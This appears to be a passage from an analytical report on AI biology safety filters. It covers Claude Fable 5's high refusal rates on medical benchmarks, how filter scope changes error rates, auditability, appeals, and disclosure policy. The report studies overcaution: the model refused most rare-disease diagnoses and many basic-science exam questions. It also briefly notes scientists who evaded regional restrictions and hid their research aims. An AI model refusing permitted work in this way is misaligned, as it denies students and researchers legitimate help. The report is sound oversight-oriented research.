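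In a follow-up, asking about one criterion at a time raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and using ordered categories instead of continuous scores raised it by 10.8. Companies that use models to label their training data could probably benefit from both changes. The result also supports using separate scales, as Linder and colleagues do for cybersecurity. However, Mahato's edits tested whether models could follow a rubric, not whether they could recognize dangerous biology.

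### Claude Fable 5 on biomedical questions

A much broader filter produced refusals when Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave Anthropic's model eight standard tests in July, as reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). Most evaluations count a refusal as a wrong answer, but this team counted refusals separately.

| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
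|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue samples | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Findings in research abstracts | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Medical scans | None |

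Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of the four text tests, including RareBench. Fable 5 was clearly capable of answering medical questions, because it was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered. It missed or refused 258 MedQA questions, including 215 that all three other models answered correctly.

The pattern of refusals varied by test. On MedQA, 92.3% of refusals were on questions from Step 1, the part of the licensing exam that covers basic science, although Step 1 made up only 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. Most refusals on the image version of MedXpertQA were also on basic science questions. On PathVQA, Okonkwo and colleagues found no clear pattern.

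On RareBench, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before, even after the team reworded the instructions to remove its role as a clinical assistant. It was most likely to refuse cases of inherited metabolic disorders in children and more willing to diagnose autoimmune diseases in adults. The team reports this difference as coming from the original run, in which Fable 5 refused nearly every case. But the figures for the separate groups of cases add up to 1,011, so they seem to describe the refusals that remained after the rewording.

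### Two explanations for the refusals

Okonkwo and colleagues compared these results with Anthropic's public description of its biology filter, which they understood to cover dual-use content that could help someone do serious harm. They cite the company's example of predicting how a genetic change would affect a virus's outer shell, which is nothing like diagnosing a child's metabolic disorder. Anthropic also says its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, and the refusal rates were far higher.

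The researchers could see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they could not tell whether the biology filter was blocking material well outside its stated scope or the refusals came from a safeguard that Anthropic had not publicly described.

Anthropic's statements make the biology filter by far the more likely cause, but they suggest that it covered more than the team assumed. Anthropic used the virus example in its launch post to show what the model could do. In the same post, it wrote that Fable would fall back to an older model on "most requests related to biology and chemistry". In August, Anthropic said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked" so that people in other fields could use the model sooner.

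A filter aimed at biology in general would also explain why Fable 5 refused so many basic-science questions and answered most questions about treating patients. It doesn't obviously explain the results on RareBench, where the questions were lists of symptoms. It also doesn't explain why Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome from the same source and refused a third. The team asked each question only once in the main test, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

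The 5% figure is also compatible with the study. It is an average over all sessions, including programming and office work, whereas every question in the study was biomedical. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filter interrupted every one, biology would add only three percentage points to the average. Biologists could therefore learn almost nothing from the figure about how often the filter would interrupt them.

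Anthropic had said that an older model would answer blocked requests, but Okonkwo and colleagues got no such answer after any of the 1,945 refusals in their study. This is probably because they used the API, the interface through which developers connect their own software to the model. The API doesn't switch models automatically unless developers set that up, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. That page is more recent than the study, but the blogger Simon Willison quoted a June notice in which Anthropic told developers that flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal. The same filter could therefore leave a developer's customer with no answer where an app user would get a slightly weaker one.

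### What Anthropic has changed since

The study describes a filter that Anthropic replaced in early August. To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote its constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it on new examples. In the company's tests, this update cut biology-related switches to an older model by about 85%. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied that figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

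Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards when it released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, and that developers still have to set up this switch themselves. The help page covers all three Fable models and dates the biology filter's last update to August 6, so Fable 5.2 seems to use the same rules as Fable 5 did after that update. These rules cover "a large fraction" of dual-use questions, such as those about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design.

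Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the July tests on the newer filter. Fable's refusal rate on MedQA would fall from 17.4% to about 2.6% if the 85% reduction applied there too, but exam questions may not resemble the traffic in Anthropic's tests. Some users were still complaining in August. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes one who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

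Anthropic also said it had checked that the new filter would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gave no figure for how much of that content the filter missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filter, which blocks less than before, also lets through more of the dangerous material.

### How the definition changes the error rate

Whether a blocked question counts as a mistake depends on what the filter is meant to detect. Fable 5's refusal of an anatomy question in July followed a rule against most biology, but the same refusal would be an error under a rule against only dangerous biology.

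An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot, and a filter catches 95% of its targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. One company wants to find the ten malicious users, who have one conversation each. Another wants to find the 1,000 conversations that contain restricted content.

| | Malicious users | Restricted content |
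|---|---|---|
| Conversations that fit the definition | 10 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 9 or 10 | 950 |
| Wrong flags | About 10,000 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 0.1% | About 9% |

Both columns assume the same traffic and filter error rates. Changing only the definition makes the share of correct flags about 90 times higher. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because it would be hard to make a filter that looks for malice equally accurate.

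The second company has not become better at finding attackers, though. Even if all ten malicious users received restricted content, at least 940 of the 950 correct flags would fall on people who meant no harm, such as a vaccine researcher asking about an approved experiment. The company would count those flags as successes because it had decided that nobody should get the content without verification, but the researcher might well call them mistakes.

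A broader definition makes the filter look even better. If the filter targeted biology in general, and 30,000 of the million conversations were about biology, the same error rates would make about 75% of the flags correct. But it would interrupt around 38,000 conversations instead of 10,000 or 11,000, and nearly all of them would be harmless.

Anthropic uses the term "false positive" in both senses. Its August announcement defines false positives as cases where a filter fires on "out-of-scope content", which would exclude a harmless virology question, because virology is in scope. The same announcement also uses the term for the ordinary biology questions that Anthropic had deliberately blocked at launch. On its help page, Anthropic lists biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't specify which sense it means. A virologist could therefore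 have harmless questions sent to Opus much more often than the low rate suggests.

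## Which definitions can be explained, checked and appealed

When a filter blocks a harmless question, the company may have to defend the decision to people who want different things. A refused researcher wants a reason for the refusal and a way to get a mistake corrected. An outside auditor wants to apply the written rule to a sample of conversations and get the same labels. The public has an interest in who decides what is blocked. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls it uncomfortable for AI companies to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

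Five questions cover most of these concerns:

1. Do two people who apply the rule to the same text give it the same label?
2. Can someone confirm from the stored conversation that the rule applied?
3. Can the company give the refused person a specific reason, and can that person contest it?
4. Does the label survive a change in government policy?
5. Do identical requests get identical treatment?

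### Three harmless requests

Suppose a student pastes in a medical exam question about how a bacterium causes disease. A biologist asks for help designing a molecule that binds to a snake toxin, as a step towards an antivenom. A virologist pastes in a draft grant proposal and asks whether it needs review as potential DGOF research. None of them means any harm, but a classifier might still flag their requests, depending on which of the three kinds of definition it uses.

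| Request | Policy category | Content-based | Intent-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam question | Outside: there is no experiment | Allow if the rule is about usable detail; block if it covers biology in general | Allow: nothing suggests harm |
| Antivenom design | Outside: none of the seven outcomes | Allow or block, depending on whether the rule is about detail or topic | Allow if the company can verify the user; otherwise unclear |
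| Grant question | Possibly inside, because the proposal may be | Allow, if the filter judges only the answer | Allow: the user is trying to follow the rules |

The exam question should be easy to classify. A federal contracting clause tied to the 2014 policy, which FindLaw reproduces, excludes "the training of scientific and technical personnel" from its definition of life sciences research. Fable 5's original filter refused many such questions anyway. Its rule was also based on content, but it went by topic, which is much cruder than going by how far an answer would help someone do harm.

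The antivenom request shows the same split. Under the 2026 policy, a snake toxin counts as a biological agent, but a molecule that neutralizes the toxin makes it less dangerous. The answer would probably be of little use to an attacker. The request still falls under toxicology and molecular design, two of the topics Fable's filter covers, so Fable would probably pass it to Opus 5.

Anthropic explains why it draws the line by topic with the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Useful research can involve making dangerous material. The antivenom team may also need a supply of the toxin to test its molecule, and a question about producing it would get a different content label from the design question, even though both serve the same project and purpose.

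Policy categories do worst on the grant question. If the proposal describes potential DGOF research, a filter that blocked every match would keep the virologist from getting help with a judgment the policy requires. The virologist should also have someone at the university to ask. Under the older rules, for example, UC San Diego's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)* tells investigators who use listed agents to notify a named institutional contact. A content-based rule allows the answer, because an explanation of a review requirement contains no laboratory help. But a filter that also checks the request might be triggered by the methods in the attached proposal.

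In May 2026, a scientist asked Claude for help writing a grant application, and Anthropic blocked the request. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the transmissibility and immune evasion of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. If the scientist had pasted in the same application and asked only whether it needed review, the policy category would have been the same, but the answer would have explained a regulation instead of improving the research plan.

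The scientist's purpose is harder to establish. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the names of researchers and institutions in its biology cases partly because it was uncertain about their aims. The company did say that the scientists had got around its regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents these cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse.

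### The five questions applied

| Question | Policy category | Content-based | Intent-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two people agree? | Often not, on borderline projects | Probably more often | Unlikely from text alone |
| Can someone check the record? | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Is there a reason the user can contest? | Yes | Yes | Only with difficulty |
| Does it survive a policy change? | The outcomes mostly do | Yes | Yes |
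| Are identical requests treated alike? | Yes, if only the text counts | Yes, if only the text counts | Not necessarily, by design |

The evidence for the first row is thin. Among experts given the official DURC definition, agreement about precautions was barely above chance. The closest thing to a test of usability is the cybersecurity study by Linder and colleagues, in which experts disagreed only slightly about how much a response would contribute to an attack. Nobody seems to have compared the three approaches on the same biology texts.

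Content-based labels are easier to check because an auditor can read the whole answer in the log. To check a policy category, the auditor would have to predict the results of an experiment from whatever part of it the user described. To check an intent-based label, the auditor would need evidence of intent, which users rarely supply. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that people don't announce a plan to build a biological weapon the way a comic-book villain would.

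*Know Your Scientist* (2026) also questions content-based labels. It argues that current systems can't reliably tell whether an output is dangerous, so companies should ask whether they trust the user, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. The argument draws on how hard it is to predict what a biological design will do. This is a serious problem for newly designed proteins, because an auditor could read the full sequence without knowing what the protein does. It is less of a problem for laboratory protocols in plain language. Identity checks do leave documents that an auditor can inspect.

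A company can give a reason under any of the three definitions, but some reasons are easier to answer. If it cites a published outcome, the biologist can reply that a molecule that blocks a toxin doesn't have that outcome. If it points to a passage, the biologist can argue that the passage is in every textbook. If it suspects the biologist of wanting to hurt people, the biologist can do little more than deny it. A lack of proof of affiliation is easier to answer, because a biologist who has an affiliation can prove it.

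Changes in policy mainly affect labels taken from policy. The University of South Alabama tells its researchers that it will update its procedures as agencies issue guidance on the 2026 policy. A company that used "potential DGOF" as a label would have to wait for the same guidance or guess what it will say. The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has not changed since 1975.

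Content-based rules don't depend on the government, but in practice they change with the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 doesn't pass biology questions to another model. Opus 5.5, which is more capable, passes dual-use questions in areas such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5. The same virology question could get the same label in both cases, but the rule for handling it is different. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but a person who is refused needs to know which model's rule applied.

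Equal treatment is simple only if the filter looks at text alone. Anthropic is also "factoring in a range of account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5, but the page doesn't name the signals. Two biologists could therefore ask the same antivenom question and get different results without knowing why.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a more transparent way to treat users differently. The system sorts the model's output into a content category and then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Users with the same credentials get the same treatment, and the company can tell a refused user which credential is missing. OpenAI's special access program is similar: vetted institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the company still blocks content associated with weaponization. Under such a system,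 someone with no institution would be told clearly why they were refused but would have no practical way to change the result.

### What refused users learn

People can't contest a decision they don't know about. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less effective on some requests about building frontier AI systems without notifying users. After an outcry, the company apologized. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that users would learn when the company rejected or downgraded their requests. Users were already told when the biology filter affected a request, according to the company notice that Willison quotes.

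Developers who connect their software to Claude get a little more information. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal usually comes with a category, such as "bio", and a short explanation. It says the "bio" category covers requests that could enable biological harm, "such as dangerous lab methods", but that beneficial research can trigger it too. The response format has no field for the rule or passage that caused the refusal. If the virologist asked the grant question through such software, the response wouldn't show whether the question or the proposal had triggered the filter.

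Anthropic's filter also blocks some content that the company considers very likely harmless, because it is close to dual-use material. The company calls this a safety margin. A user whose question falls within the margin can't win an appeal by showing that the question is harmless, since Anthropic may already think so. An honest explanation would be that the filter isn't precise enough to allow the question safely.

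Developers also pay for biology refusals, even when the filter stops a request before the model writes anything. Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. It doesn't publish the false positive rate for biology on that page, so a developer with many wrongly refused customers has no figure to compare with their own.

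OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a similar system. A check may delay or stop an answer, and OpenAI stresses that a notice about a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. It advises people whose biology requests are blocked to focus on safety, prevention, analysis or risk mitigation and to leave out unnecessary procedural detail. That advice might suit the virologist, but it is less helpful to an antivenom researcher, because the procedure may be exactly what they need.

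OpenAI adds that changing the wording "does not change whether a request is allowed", as a content-based rule should imply. Anthropic's older *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggested that blocked users could provide more context about their legitimate use, which is closer to an intent-based rule. The two pieces of advice don't quite contradict each other, since OpenAI also asks for enough context to explain the outcome the user wants. But a refused researcher could reasonably wonder whether an explanation would affect the decision.

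The notice a user sees may explain little. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that Codex, the company's coding agent, had stopped during overnight research work. The notice referred to biological research that "could pose security risks" and invited eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access. The same notice appeared when the user asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. This is one person's account, but the notice as quoted gives only a general subject and a program to apply to.

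### Appeals against bans, but not against blocks

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to offer a formal appeal against a single refusal. Anthropic asks users to report mistakes with a feedback button. OpenAI has a thumbs-down button, and if it repeatedly blocks a user's harmless requests, the user can contact support with the request ID and a short description of the task. These reports may improve the filters, but neither company promises to reconsider the refused request.

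Anthropic and OpenAI both hear appeals about accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to an appeal form that its safeguards team reviews. OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, but doesn't guarantee that it will restore an account.

A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that OpenAI may block an identifier completely after a "high confidence" violation, and that risky or suspicious biology or chemistry activity can lead to such a block. It also states that OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so even a user who could prove that the block was a mistake would remain blocked under that identifier. The page describes sorting requests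 into risk thresholds but doesn't define them.

The available figures on appeals are not very informative. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026. If the appeals and outcomes mostly concern bans from that period, roughly 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and about one appeal in ten succeeded. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months.

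None of this shows how well Anthropic applies its biology rules. The totals aren't divided by type of violation, and the company also bans people for reasons such as opening an account from an unsupported country. A low rate of appeal could mean that most bans were correct, or that most banned users were spammers who opened another account. A researcher who gets a weaker answer from Opus instead of a ban wouldn't appear in the figures.

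### GovAI's recommendations

If individuals can't appeal a block, outsiders could at least check how often a filter makes mistakes. GovAI's 2026 report on biological safeguards recommends making test results comparable across companies. Each developer would test its safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish the results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on benign prompts. It would also report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.

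The breakdown by category matters because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a company tests 1,000 harmless prompts, 50 of them about toxins, and its filter wrongly blocks 20 of the toxin prompts and nothing else. The overall false-positive rate is 2%, but the rate for toxin prompts is 40%. A table by category would show our antivenom biologist, and anyone auditing the company, where the problem is.

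Shared benchmarks would also limit a company's freedom to choose what counts as a mistake. With a benchmark such as SecureBio's BioTIER, someone else has already decided which prompts are harmless. The company could disagree with those labels, but it would have to do so openly.

GovAI's second principle is that companies should report on each major deployment of a model, because its safeguards may differ between them. For example, a single figure for Fable 5 would combine app users, who get an answer from Opus 5 when the filter blocks a biology question, with developers' customers, who may get no answer.

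Under one of the two remaining principles, developers should specify how safeguards will become stricter as a model gives more biological help, even within the same official capability tier, and should report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings. The last principle is that they should create trusted-access programs for vetted researchers, with extra oversight to compensate for any relaxed restrictions.

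GovAI presents these as steps companies can take now, not as a complete standard. It notes that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model itself and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It also outlines how evaluators might eventually combine results for all the parts into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is safe enough against different kinds of attacker.

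These recommendations would help auditors and the public more than they would help someone whose request was refused. A toxin researcher could use the published rates to choose a different model or support a complaint, but couldn't tell from them why the model refused a particular request.

### How much to publish

Companies have a serious reason not to publish their complete rules. A full rule, with examples on both sides of the line, would show attackers which topics worry experts and how much detail a filter allows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar argument about tests of what models can do in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It warns of information hazards and of "attention hazards", in which a report draws people's attention to a danger they might not have considered. Withholding a document is also easier to reverse than publishing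 it, because a company can't reliably withdraw what it has published.

The Forum therefore sorts information into three tiers. Companies would generally publish their research questions, general methods and main findings. They would share detailed methods and fully specified threats only with trusted experts, governments and other developers. They would share specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets only with the few parties that need them.

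Keeping test items and known weaknesses secret makes sense, but that doesn't justify withholding a general definition, an error rate or an appeals procedure. When SecureBio tests models privately, for example, it keeps solutions and scoring information from the developers and reports only summary statistics. Governments have published their definitions of dangerous research since the DURC policy of 2012. Anthropic's researchers published the rules behind their experimental chemical weapons filter, including the list of harmless topics, but the company only described its August rewrite of the biology rules.

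Some evidence also suggests that companies keep more secret than security requires. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) finds that the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro each included useful details that the others left out. If one company can safely publish a detail, the others need a particular reason to withhold the equivalent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* accepts that companies may be vague partly to avoid spreading hazardous information, but says this is "unlikely to be the full story".

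The comparison of model reports used *STREAM*, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is meant to help developers present chemical and biological test results clearly enough for outsiders to judge them. Like the Forum's tiers, it covers tests of dangerous capabilities, so a company would need to adapt it before using it to report on filter labels.

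The reply is less convincing for examples close to the boundary. Biosafety staff asked for such examples when they struggled with the 2024 policy, and these examples would best help a refused researcher understand a decision. They are also the most likely to be useful to an attacker. A company could show them in confidence to outside auditors, as the Forum's middle tier would allow. The auditors could label the examples themselves and publish how often they agreed with the company, but the researcher still wouldn't see them.
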